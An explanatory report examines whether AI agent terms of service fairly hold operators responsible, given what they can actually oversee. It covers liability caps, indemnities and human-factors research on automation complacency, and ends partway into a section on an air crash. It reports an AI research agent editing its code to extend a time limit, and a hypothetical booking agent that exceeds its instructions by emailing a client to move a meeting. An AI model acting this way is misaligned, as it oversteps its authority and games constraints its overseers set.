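# Whether Disclaimers Placing Responsibility on AI Agent Operators Match What Operators Can Oversee

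## Who operates an AI agent, and what does overseeing it require?

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps towards it and carries them out through software tools such as browsers, files, code and payment accounts. Its operator is the person or business that starts it and gives it its task and its access. Companies that build or host agents commonly write responsibility disclaimers, which are terms that leave the operator answerable for what the agent does.

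It is hard to judge whether the disclaimers match what operators can oversee, because people tend to conflate who is named as responsible in the terms, who could have prevented a given harm, and who ends up paying for it. These may be different parties.

### How an agent turns a goal into actions

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent as a large language model joined to an action layer. The model interprets the goal and breaks it into a plan. The action layer carries out the plan through tool calls, which are requests to other software to take actions such as opening a web page, running a program, editing a file or sending a message. The model may revise the plan as results and errors come back, so a run can end with steps that nobody foresaw at its start. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues,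 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, includes only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle under-specified instructions.

In a hypothetical case, Ana, who runs a small design firm in Berlin, asks an agent to book her a return flight to Lisbon for under €400, in time for a client meeting at 9:30 on Thursday. She connects her calendar, her email and the company card. The model produces a plan (check the calendar, search fares, choose one, pay, file the ticket), and each item becomes one or more tool calls. Every flight that would get her there in time costs more than €400, and Ana's instruction does not cover this. The agent could exceed the budget or stop and ask. Instead, it buys a non-refundable ticket for a flight that lands at ten and writes to the client from Ana's account to move the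 meeting to noon. The client has hired a photographer for the morning and pays for the idle hours.

Ana delegated some labour and also the judgment about how to do it, which Passi and Singh call discretion. Delegating that judgment is largely the point of using an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that a driverless taxi would be useless to the public if the rider had to specify every action on the way to the destination. The user sets a goal and some constraints, and the system works out how to achieve it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the same point to supervision. They imagine a secretary agent that handles dozens of emails an hour, and observe that its owner could review each action only by turning the whole job back into a series of her own decisions. Checking for patterns periodically would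 preserve the agent's autonomy, but it would be too coarse to protect the things she cares about, such as the confidentiality of particular correspondents.

Discretion also allows errors, which Passi and Singh describe as the goal-plan-execution gap. The model can misread the goal when it forms the plan, and the plan can go wrong again when the agent carries it out. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a research agent that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. In testing, when its experiments exceeded the researchers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Ana's agent similarly treated a constraint as something it could change when it moved the meeting.

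### The parties, and who counts as an "operator"

Several parties stand between the training of a model and the client's wasted morning.

| Party | What it does | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the underlying language model | The AI company whose model reads her request |
| Agent developer | Joins the model to tools; designs its settings, displays and stop controls | The maker of the booking agent |
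| Business operator | Puts the agent to work and grants it access | Ana's firm |
| Individual user | Gives the agent a particular task | Ana |
| Platform | Runs a service on which the agent acts, under terms of its own | The airline's website, the email provider |
| Third party | Feels the effects without any contract with the developer | The client |

One party can have several of these roles. Ana is both operator and user, as is anyone who runs an agent for themselves. In a large firm, however, one department may choose the product and its permissions while an employee elsewhere types in the task. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for its ChatGPT Agent, but most makers of the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued do not own the model they depend on. Almost all of those agents rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

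Some products, such as HubSpot's Breeze, let a business assemble its own agents. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as the joint work of the software company and its customer, neither of which can see or fully control what the other contributed. The software company cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect the model's underlying behavior. The researchers add that this mutual ignorance can also lead to more robust designs. Once the agent is live, an incoming email or a changed database record may trigger it with no person present.

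Platforms and third parties have even less information. A website's owner has no say in the design of a browser agent that visits the site, and often has no relationship with the company that made it. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Without that disclosure, Ana's client may well believe that Ana wrote the email.

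Companies, lawmakers and researchers use the word "operator" for different people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, defines operators as the companies and individuals who access Claude through its programming interface, typically to build products. If the maker of Ana's booking agent built it on Claude, that maker is the operator and Ana is a user. The EU's AI Act defines the term much more broadly. In the European Commission's *Article 3* text, "operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A "deployer" is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Ana's firm is therefore a deployer when the agent books her business trip, but Ana is not one when it books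 her holiday.

Researchers who grade autonomy use "operator" in yet another sense. On the five-level scale that Staufer and colleagues adopt, the user of the least autonomous system is an "operator", who directs the work and makes the decisions. At higher levels, the user becomes a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. A person whom a contract treats as the operator of a highly autonomous agent would therefore be an observer on this scale. In what follows, "operator" means the person or business that sets the agent running, as defined at the start, so Ana is an operator on holiday as well as at work.

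### Four things "responsible" can mean

A sentence such as "the operator is responsible for the agent" can mean at least four things, and some of them can be true while others are false.

Calling an operator responsible may mean that the operator has a task. Checking the booking was already Ana's job before anything went wrong. Anthropic's document uses the word this way when it states that operators, by accepting its usage policies, take on responsibility for ensuring that Claude is used appropriately on their platforms. The same passage acknowledges that operators who deploy Claude to the public often don't monitor conversations in real time, and it describes Anthropic as "ultimately responsible for Claude". These statements are compatible if each company has its own task, but they would be much harder to reconcile if "responsible" meant "solely to blame".

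*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosophical literature to set out three conditions for moral responsibility. A person is morally responsible for something only if they had the power to make a relevant difference to it (causal power), knew enough about the situation they were deciding in (epistemic access), and could choose a course of action and follow it through (self-control). Ana had no idea that the agent might write to her client. On this account, she is not morally responsible for the email if she could not reasonably have known enough to prevent it. One might reply that anyone who connects an email account to an agent ought to wonder what it will send, and much of the dispute over disclaimers is about whether that reply is right.

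Owing compensation is another separate matter. Somebody has to bear the cost of the idle photographer, and under strict liability the law sometimes places such a cost on a party who was not careless. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their moral definition of responsibility into the law, because legal definitions vary between fields of law and between legal systems.

Finally, the operator may owe an account of what happened. Sterz and colleagues borrow a definition of this duty as "an obligation to explain and to justify". Baum and colleagues argue that whoever delegates to an agent has this duty regardless of fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Ana decided what to connect, so the client may fairly ask her for an explanation even if nobody blames her. But if the agent keeps no usable record of why it moved the meeting, Ana can't give the explanation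 she owes.

A contract can assign Ana the task and, within legal limits, the financial liability. But if Sterz and colleagues are right about the conditions for blame, a contract alone cannot make her blameworthy, because blame depends on what she knew and could do.

### What effective oversight requires

Developers usually answer that the operator can always step in. When OpenAI announced its agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it or take over the browser. Passi and Singh consider this an incomplete account of oversight. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and on research into human supervision, they name four components that effective oversight needs. This report uses those components to assess every later claim about what operators can do.

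- **Knowledge** is an adequate understanding of what the system can do, where it tends to fail and what its controls are for.
- **Observation** is a sufficient view of what the agent is doing, including its intermediate steps, its assumptions and the information it relies on, in a form the person can interpret.
- **Control** is the ability to direct the work: to limit the agent's tools and data, to require confirmation for certain actions and to rule others out.
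- **Timely intervention** is the ability to pause, redirect, undo or shut down the agent before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three, as Ana's booking shows. Suppose her agent has a stop button that works perfectly. While the agent runs, the screen shows "Searching flights", then "Booking", then "Updating calendar". A single approval prompt asks whether to pay €362 to the airline, and she allows it because the sum is under her limit. She can press stop at any moment but sees no reason to, because she doesn't know that the agent might treat the time of a meeting as adjustable, and the screen doesn't show the arrival time or the email. The product also has no setting that would let the agent read her messages without sending any. By the time the client's puzzled reply arrives, the ticket is paid for and the agent has finished, so pressing stop would no longer help.

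The same button could have been useful in a different product. Ana would have caught the problem in seconds if the agent could only draft emails and the prompt had read "No flight under €400 arrives before 9:30; pay more, or arrive at ten?" Passi and Singh did not survey the market, but they judge that builders of the agent systems they have observed put intervention, and sometimes control, ahead of knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done.

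They also sort oversight by when it happens. Steering comes before the agent runs, when the operator sets limits, grants permissions and explains the task. Monitoring happens during the run, and auditing happens afterwards, when someone reconstructs what the agent did and corrects what they can. This division resembles the five functions that the engineer Thomas Sheridan, whose work on automated systems Baum and colleagues take up, gave the human supervisor: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Baum and colleagues argue that with agents the useful work shifts towards the start and end of that list, because close monitoring cancels the benefit of delegating. Steering can also reduce that benefit. An operator who tries to foresee every detail may end up doing most of the thinking that the agent was supposed to save, and nothing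 in Ana's experience would have prompted her to write "do not reschedule my meetings".

The four components overlap heavily with the conditions for blame. Knowledge and observation make up what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and control and intervention amount to causal power. They say effective oversight also requires self-control, which dull monitoring work can weaken, and fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. They summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, an operator who lacks the means of effective oversight also lacks part of what would make blame fair.

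*Don't blame me* (2026) reports a study in which some overseers had a meaningful choice before a drone crashed and others had none. Those with none thought they had known less about the situation and had done less to cause the crash. These are the overseers' own perceptions, which can differ from how much power they really had.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, assesses oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The four components are a more practical test for contract terms, because a disclaimer assigns responsibility before anyone knows the outcome, and an operator with no oversight may avoid harm by luck. The framework does clarify what observation and intervention involve. Observation requires that information is available and that the overseer notices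 it and interprets it correctly. An intervention must be within the overseer's authority and skill, and worth the time, effort and money it takes. Ana could have halted the agent after every step, but that would have saved her little or no effort over booking the flight herself.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. Someone working in real time corrects single outputs, someone with a longer view watches for patterns and has the system redesigned or retrained, and someone else enforces legal and contractual duties. Ana works only in real time. If the booking agent moves meetings for thousands of customers, she will see one instance, and only a developer can find the pattern and remove it. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made of several interacting models or agents, and that these systems may also need guardrails set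 before deployment. They write that responsibility without the ability to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control.

Oversight can be effective without perfect knowledge or total control. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the situation. A factory robot may need a stop button within reach, while for software that ranks university applications, it may be enough that admissions staff can disregard the ranking and report problems. The oversight an AI agent needs also varies, often within one product. If an agent drafts emails for Ana to send, she needs to do little more than read them. Once it can send them in her name, she needs a way to set limits in advance on whom it may write to and what it may promise.

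## What do terms of service make operators responsible for?

When Ana opened her account with the maker of her booking agent, she agreed to a contract that largely determines whether she or the company bears a loss. Such contracts usually combine several clauses. An attribution clause treats whatever the agent does as the operator's own act. A duty to monitor makes the operator responsible for supervising the agent. An "as is" disclaimer withdraws promises about how well the product works, and a liability cap limits what the company pays if it is still liable. An indemnity requires the operator to cover the company's losses when an outsider brings a claim. Business contracts often add a denial of agency, which states that the company is not the customer's legal representative.

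The wording depends on who the customer is and where they live. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026, apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. People in those places have separate terms, and businesses and developers have their own agreement. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, add rules for particular products and prevail if the documents conflict. The US consumer wording quoted below would not apply to Ana, who owns a business in Berlin.

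### Treating the agent's acts as the operator's

OpenAI's most direct clause making users responsible for agents concerns dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026. The user decides what access, authority and instructions a dot gets, and OpenAI states, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the clause's addition to 30 September 2026.

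ConductAtlas's summary describes users as "liable" for the transactions their agents make. OpenAI's own text, as it stood on 13 November, uses only the less definite word "responsible", which could mean that a customer has to check a purchase and dispute any error, or simply has to pay for it. OpenAI explicitly makes users responsible for checking purchases but only implies that they must pay for them.

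Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, have a broader clause that makes the user responsible for "all Actions". The terms define "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software or interacting with other systems. The user also acknowledges that Actions may not "operate as you intended". Together, these provisions leave little doubt that the user is responsible for an agent's mistakes.

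OpenAI's phrase "on your behalf" leaves more room for argument when an agent exceeds its instructions. Ana never told her agent to write to the client, so she could argue that it didn't send the email on her behalf. OpenAI could answer that the agent was pursuing her task through an account she had connected. OpenAI's reading seems more likely, because the clause ties responsibility to the access the user grants as well as to the user's instructions. On Ana's reading, the clause would also fail to cover most of the cases in which a customer would want to contest it.

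Older clauses may lead to the same result. Both companies make users responsible for all activity under their accounts. This rule makes sense for shared passwords, but it also covers an agent that has logged in. ConductAtlas' *User Solely Responsible For App Actions* (2026) counts a similar provision on 282 of 352 platforms. But its category is broad enough to include Glassdoor's rule about keeping passwords secret, so the count is poor evidence of how many companies have written terms for AI agents.

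### The duty to monitor

The dots clause also requires users to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting clear instructions and limits and reviewing the agent's actions and communications. For purchases, users must give suitable guidance, watch their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider.

Of the four components of effective oversight, OpenAI asks operators for control before the run and observation during or after it. But the dots section does not commit OpenAI to giving them any particular record, warning or delay. A business may get more, since according to OpenAI's service terms, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to access logs of how people in their organization use it.

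The word "appropriate" makes the duty flexible, so an operator needn't watch an agent that compares internet tariffs as closely as one that pays suppliers. But it also makes it hard to know in advance how much supervision is enough, and after a large loss almost any amount may look like too little. Even careful supervision doesn't release the operator from the attribution clause. Suppose Ana sets sensible limits and reads every message her agent shows her, and it still does something she could not have foreseen. She has met the duty to monitor, but the contract still makes her responsible for the action, which is rather like strict liability between the two parties.

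Other supervision clauses were first written for chatbots and fit agents less well. OpenAI's consumer terms require users to evaluate output before using or sharing it, with human review "as appropriate". Anthropic tells users not to rely on outputs or Actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". A user can check a chatbot's paragraph before using it, but can check an agent's email before it is sent only if the agent waits for review.

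Outright prohibitions give operators clearer guidance. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (17 July 2025) tells users not to automate stock trading, or to make automated decisions about matters such as credit, employment, housing or insurance without human involvement. Anthropic's consumer terms bar users from relying on Actions to buy or sell securities. Loyal Agents, a project proposing that providers accept defined duties to the people their agents serve, reviewed four companies' consumer terms in April 2026. It found a similar restriction in xAI's terms of 10 April 2026, which prohibit "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect people's safety, legal or material rights, or well-being. An operator can follow such rules at the steering stage by never giving the agent that work. They would not have helped Ana, because these agents are meant for tasks like booking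 a flight.

Developers also reserve the right to change the product that the operator is supposed to understand. Anthropic may modify its consumer services without notice, although it commits to trying to give advance notice if it stops offering one. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its contract for businesses, requires notice of an update that materially reduces functionality, but not of every change in behavior that might make earlier tests out of date. Customers may test what the system does, but both companies prohibit reverse engineering it to learn how it works, with exceptions where the law requires them. OpenAI's business agreement still makes customers solely responsible for evaluating the system's output.

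### How much an operator can recover

Tom, a hypothetical florist, pays $20 a month for a personal plan with an agent that reorders his stock. The agent orders $40,000 of cut flowers for a week when the shop is shut. The wholesaler won't take them back, and Tom wants the agent's developer to pay.

He first needs a legal basis for his claim. The obvious one is that the product didn't work as it should have, but an "as is" clause disclaims any promise that it would. Anthropic's October 2025 version explicitly covers Actions and places their use "solely at your own risk". OpenAI's January 2026 consumer terms also disclaim any warranty that the service will be accurate or free of errors.

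If Tom finds another basis for a claim, such as negligence, the contract may still exclude the type of loss. OpenAI's terms exclude indirect and consequential damages, including lost profits. The price of the wasted flowers may fall outside that exclusion, because Tom spent that money directly. If the agent had cancelled his Mother's Day orders and cost him $40,000 in profit, he might recover nothing. Anthropic's terms also exclude direct damages.

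The cap matters only then. Google's general terms of 22 May 2024, which Loyal Agents found still applied to Gemini in April 2026, limit liability to the greater of $200 or twelve months' fees. Tom has paid $240 in fees (12 × $20), so he can recover at most $240 under the contract. He bears the other $39,760, or 99.4% of the loss. The other companies' caps would leave him in much the same position.

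| Company | Date of consumer terms | Liability cap | Tom's maximum | Maximum on a free plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 22 May 2024 | Greater of $200 or twelve months' fees | $240 | $200 |
| OpenAI | 1 January 2026 | Greater of $100 or twelve months' fees for the service concerned | $240 | $100 |
| xAI | 10 April 2026 | Greater of $100 or fees paid | $240, counting one year's fees | $100 |
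| Anthropic | 8 October 2025 | Greater of $100 or six months' fees | $120 | $100 |

The date of payment can matter too. If Tom had paid Anthropic the whole $240 eight months before the loss, he would have paid nothing in the relevant six months, and on a literal reading he could recover at most $100.

These figures cap only what the developer owes Tom, and only as far as the law allows. The wholesaler can still demand the full price, and Tom may have a separate claim against his card provider. OpenAI's dots clause directs customers with a payment error to the bank or payment provider. Whether the bank must help depends on its own terms and payment law, and it may decide that Tom authorized the agent to pay.

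Developers have a commercial reason to cap their liability. Anthropic states in its terms that it would not offer the service without the caps. A company that charges $20 a month can't easily insure every account a customer might connect, because it doesn't know whether an agent will order printer paper or $40,000 of flowers. This reason explains a limit on unpredictable losses better than a limit on losses from a fault that the developer knew about and could have fixed. The consumer caps at OpenAI and Anthropic make no express exception for such faults, although the law may.

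Caps tied to fees are much less severe for large customers. The May 2025 business agreement limits each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary of a later version, gives the same limit. A retailer that spends $5,000 a month has a cap of $60,000, so the cap alone would not stop it from recovering the full $40,000. In the May 2025 version, the cap also does not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. The retailer has better contract terms than Tom and can probably afford more supervision.

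Customers with small claims can't easily combine them. OpenAI's US consumer terms require individual arbitration for most disputes and prohibit class actions. Users may opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and small-claims courts remain available. When at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers bring substantially similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration provider handles them in batches of up to 50. If one defect caused the same bad order for thousands of florists, each would still have a claim worth a few hundred dollars at most.

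### When someone outside the contract suffers the loss

Under the indemnity, Tom pays the developer. Suppose Tom's agent publishes a false statement that a rival florist sells diseased plants. The rival loses $40,000 in business and sues the developer. The rival never accepted the developer's terms, so the cap in Tom's contract doesn't limit this claim.

Under Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025, the user must cover the company's losses from claims related to their use of the services or the Actions, including reasonable lawyers' fees. If the rival won $40,000 from Anthropic, Tom could owe the whole sum and the legal costs, because the cap protects only the company and its partners. Anthropic can also take exclusive control of the defense Tom would be paying for, even if he never saw the statement that led to the claim.

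OpenAI's consumer terms of January 2026 require an indemnity from any business or organization that accepts them, even a florist's shop, but not from a private individual. For individuals, this exemption is the largest difference between the two companies' contracts.

The indemnity has the greatest effect on who ends up paying. It can require Tom to reimburse the developer even if a court ordered the developer to pay because only the developer could have prevented the false statement, for instance by training the model differently.

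### Denying an agency relationship

In law, an agent acts for another person, called the principal. A human agent usually owes the principal duties such as loyalty, care and obedience. If a human agent managing Ana's bookings had moved her meeting without permission, she could have complained that the agent had broken those duties.

Business contracts commonly exclude an agency relationship between the customer and the developer. In the Services Agreement effective 1 January 2026, as Loyal Agents quotes it, OpenAI and its customer "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors". xAI's enterprise terms, as they stood in April 2026, also rule out any partnership, employment or agency. These clauses concern the companies, not the software. If the contract also has an attribution clause, the AI agent's acts count as the customer's, as a human agent's often would, but the company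 that supplies the AI agent accepts none of the duties that a human agent would owe in return.

This wording may not reflect a considered decision about AI. Companies routinely use independent-contractor clauses when they buy and sell all sorts of services, and xAI's list, which also includes joint ventures and franchises, looks like standard contract language.

Loyal Agents sorted terms of service into four groups. The first expressly denies agency or similar duties. The second, which the project calls implicit risk allocation, shifts risk to the user without denying agency or accepting any duty of loyalty. The third neither denies such duties nor shifts risk. In the fourth, the provider voluntarily accepts defined duties, such as obeying instructions, disclosing conflicts of interest or seeking confirmation. The consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that the project retrieved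 on 19 April 2026 all fell under implicit risk allocation, and paying for a subscription made no material difference.

"Implicit" describes how these terms deal with duties of loyalty. They transfer risk explicitly, often in capital letters, and OpenAI's dots clause, which came after the survey, does so even more explicitly. ChatGPT would probably stay in the same group, because the new clause neither denies an agency relationship nor accepts a duty to the user.

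### How business contracts pass risk down the chain

Ana's contract may be only the last of several. Suppose the maker of her booking agent uses OpenAI's model through its programming interface, under the May 2025 agreement. The maker is then OpenAI's customer, and the agreement calls Ana an end user.

Under OpenAI's terms, the maker is responsible for all activity under its account, including what people do through its product. The maker is also solely responsible for how it uses the model's output and for judging whether that output is accurate and suitable. If Ana's client sues OpenAI, the maker must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the product it built or to "Customer Content", which the agreement defines to include both the maker's input and the model's output. The maker may therefore have to cover a claim about text that OpenAI's model wrote.

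The agreement's general cap on liability applies to both sides but excludes indemnities. If OpenAI's model repeatedly fails and the maker loses business, the maker can generally recover no more than a year's fees. The cap doesn't limit what the maker owes under its promise to cover outsiders' claims against OpenAI.

A sensible agent maker will want to pass that exposure on. It can write an attribution clause and an indemnity into its own terms, so that Ana covers the maker for claims about her bookings just as the maker covers OpenAI. Each contract may be reasonable between the companies that sign it, but the risk may end up with a customer who had no part in training the model or designing the agent. *Loyal Agents* points out that this isn't inevitable, because a company further down the chain can accept duties to its customers even if the model developer accepts none.

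The May 2025 agreement incorporates OpenAI's product-specific terms, including the duty to monitor, and requires a business to indemnify OpenAI for third-party claims related to use that breaches the agreement. A firm that uses dots and fails to supervise them appropriately may therefore be in breach, and that alone may also require it to indemnify OpenAI for related claims.

OpenAI has similar arrangements with other participants. Its service terms of November 2026 make people who build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, solely responsible for the instructions and connections they add and for any output based on them. Users of those GPTs get a warning to choose only ones they "know and trust". Merchants appear to be in a comparable position to builders. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap the company's total liability at $1,000 and require merchants to indemnify it.

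The client who hired the photographer gains nothing from these promises, and OpenAI's business agreement specifically denies outsiders any right to enforce it. The client's rights depend on the general law, which may allow a claim against Ana, the maker or OpenAI regardless of how they have agreed to divide the cost.

### What developers promise in return

The contracts do give the provider some duties towards the operator, mostly when the operator is a business. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will materially match their documentation. It also commits to security measures and agrees to supply an independent audit report once a year on request. If OpenAI breaches the security commitment, it cannot rely on the general exclusion of indirect losses, although the overall cap on its liability still applies.

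OpenAI's most valuable promise, in its November 2026 service terms, is to indemnify business customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. The May 2025 agreement places no cap on this indemnity. The business that bought access from OpenAI may therefore be fully covered if an agent illustrates Ana's brochure with a picture too close to a photographer's work, but the indemnity does not apply if the agent deletes the photographer's files.

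The conditions on the intellectual-property promise come closer than most clauses to matching responsibility with oversight, because they depend on what the customer knew or controlled. OpenAI keeps the risk unless the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or disabled or ignored a relevant safety feature that OpenAI had provided. The dots clause has no comparable exception for an operator who supervised the agent properly. OpenAI also excludes beta products from its indemnities, although operators are likely to know least about how those products fail.

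Consumers get less. OpenAI promises them 30 days' notice of changes that materially disadvantage them, and a refund of prepaid, unused services if it discontinues a product, but these commitments have little to do with what an agent does.

### The terms beside the marketing

OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, published on 29 September 2026, describes dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything" and includes the heading "You're always in control". ConductAtlas recorded OpenAI's new responsibility clause the next day. The two messages are partly consistent. If users really are in control, there is a good case for making them responsible, and the clause starts with the user's decisions about access and instructions.

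The attention that the service terms require from users is harder to reconcile with how OpenAI promotes dots. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) presents dots as a way to gain "more time and attention" for other things. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* added that dots "find ways to help before you ask". The service terms require the user to set limits for that work and review it. Both are harder when the agent chooses its own tasks, because the user can't write specific instructions for a task they haven't thought of.

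Connected apps widen the gap between what operators are responsible for and what they can oversee. OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says a dot can work around the clock and connect to more than 4,000 apps. In its service terms, OpenAI tells users in capital letters not to enable an app unless they know and trust it and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy. Someone who connects twenty apps therefore has up to forty documents to read before the agent starts work.

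OpenAI's announcements also describe safeguards that would help. Users can set custom rules, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts. In one of the company's examples from December, the dot notices that a television has dropped in price and prepares a refund request, but starts it only "once you approve". A product much like this would have saved Ana's meeting. But in the dots section of the service terms, OpenAI doesn't promise that the check will catch a harmful action, or that the agent will ask before every consequential one. Business customers may be able to argue that the warranty covers a published description of a safeguard, because the May 2025 agreement defines documentation to include documentation that OpenAI makes publicly available. OpenAI could reply that a launch announcement is advertising. Consumers like Tom can't make the warranty argument, because OpenAI's US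 consumer terms disclaim every warranty that the law allows the company to disclaim.

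## Why do people struggle to supervise automation that usually works?

The contracts require operators to watch their agents, review the results and catch errors. Psychologists and engineers have studied people doing this kind of work since the Second World War, mostly in radar rooms, cockpits and industrial control rooms. They have found that people are especially bad at it when failures are rare.

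### How attention and skill fade

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the simplest kind of monitoring after the Royal Air Force asked for research on radar operators, who spent long shifts looking for faint signals. His Clock Test was a laboratory substitute for their screens. Participants watched a pointer step around a blank dial and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Detection fell by about 10 percent within half an hour, then more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Shorter shifts, breaks and feedback reduced it, and so did amphetamines in the short term.

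Mackworth's participants had nothing else to do, and they knew what to look for. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people who supervise industrial plants have a harder job. Designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which are usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

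Citing Mackworth's work, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

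Taking over from automation is difficult too. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Those who ran a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator responding to an alarm may have only seconds, and probably needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

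Bainbridge thought that supervising a computer's decisions could be "an impossible task". A computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the person can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should decide which results to accept. This applies only partly to Ana. She can't check every fare her agent compared, but she knows better than the agent whether her client will mind moving a meeting.

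Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, and the system then failed. Participants with poorer situation awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what was going on, took longer to decide after the failure. Participants who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from active to passive processing. People who watch a machine choose can skip working out what the choice depends on, which they would have to do if they made it themselves. Human-factors researchers call the resulting difficulty in taking over after a failure the out-of-the-loop problem.

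Endsley and David Kaber later compared ways of dividing a simulated control task between person and computer, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). While the computer worked, people gained most from having it carry out the actions. After it failed, they recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. This is worrying for agents, because an agent also carries out the actions that a chatbot would leave to the user.

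### Why reliability makes failures harder to catch

Few operators will watch an agent continuously for two hours. More often they have other work and check on the agent less and less. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that automation complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Automation bias, the related tendency to give too much weight to a machine's recommendations, leads people to miss problems because the machine didn't flag them (errors of omission) and to follow bad advice (errors of commission).

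If Ana stops reading her agent's messages because she has a deadline, she is being complacent. If she assumes a flight is suitable because the agent raised no concern, she makes an error of omission. If the agent recommends the flight that lands at ten and she approves it even though her open calendar shows a conflict, she makes an error of commission.

Checking a machine less because it rarely fails can be sensible rather than complacent. Suppose each check takes Ana 30 seconds and she values her time at €60 an hour, so each check costs her 50 cents. If the agent gets one action in 20 wrong, she spends €10 of her time for every error she finds. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, she spends €500, or more than eight hours. When a typical error costs €400, it is worth checking everything the worse agent does and almost nothing the better one does. She should still check actions where an error would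 be unusually expensive, if she can identify them in advance.

Reliability also changes how much of the remaining harm Ana can prevent. Over 1,000 actions, the worse agent makes 50 errors. If she catches 45 of them, five get through. The better agent makes one error, which she misses because she has stopped looking. She and her clients are better off with the better agent, but she catches none of its errors, compared with 90% of the worse agent's. Passi and Singh are therefore right that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, though it can also be much safer. As agents improve, a responsibility disclaimer may cover a growing share of errors that the operator would not have caught.

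Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. Bainbridge explained that training has limits because trainers cannot teach operators about unknown faults. They can teach general strategies for diagnosing strange behavior, but operators then need chances to use them.

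People can keep trusting a machine even after seeing it fail. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which participants in a simulated fire followed a robot guide instead of taking a clearly marked exit, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier.

Changing the task works better. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* starts from the established finding that periodically returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. An agent could do something similar by handing Ana every tenth booking to complete herself, though this would take away some of the convenience she is paying for. Bainbridge warned against making the machine fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. She also cited a study in which a computer aid made performance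 worse because people still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

A contract clause that requires users to review an agent's work is closer to an instruction than to a change in the task. It adds a financial motive, which might help with a user who doesn't bother to check, but it won't help a busy user find the one wrong action among a thousand.

### Sriwijaya Air Flight 182

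On 9 January 2021, a Boeing 737-500 crashed into the sea minutes after taking off from Jakarta, and all 62 people on board died. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) published its final report in November 2022. *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021*, a detailed summary of that report, explains how the pilots lost control of a plane that had been flying on autopilot.

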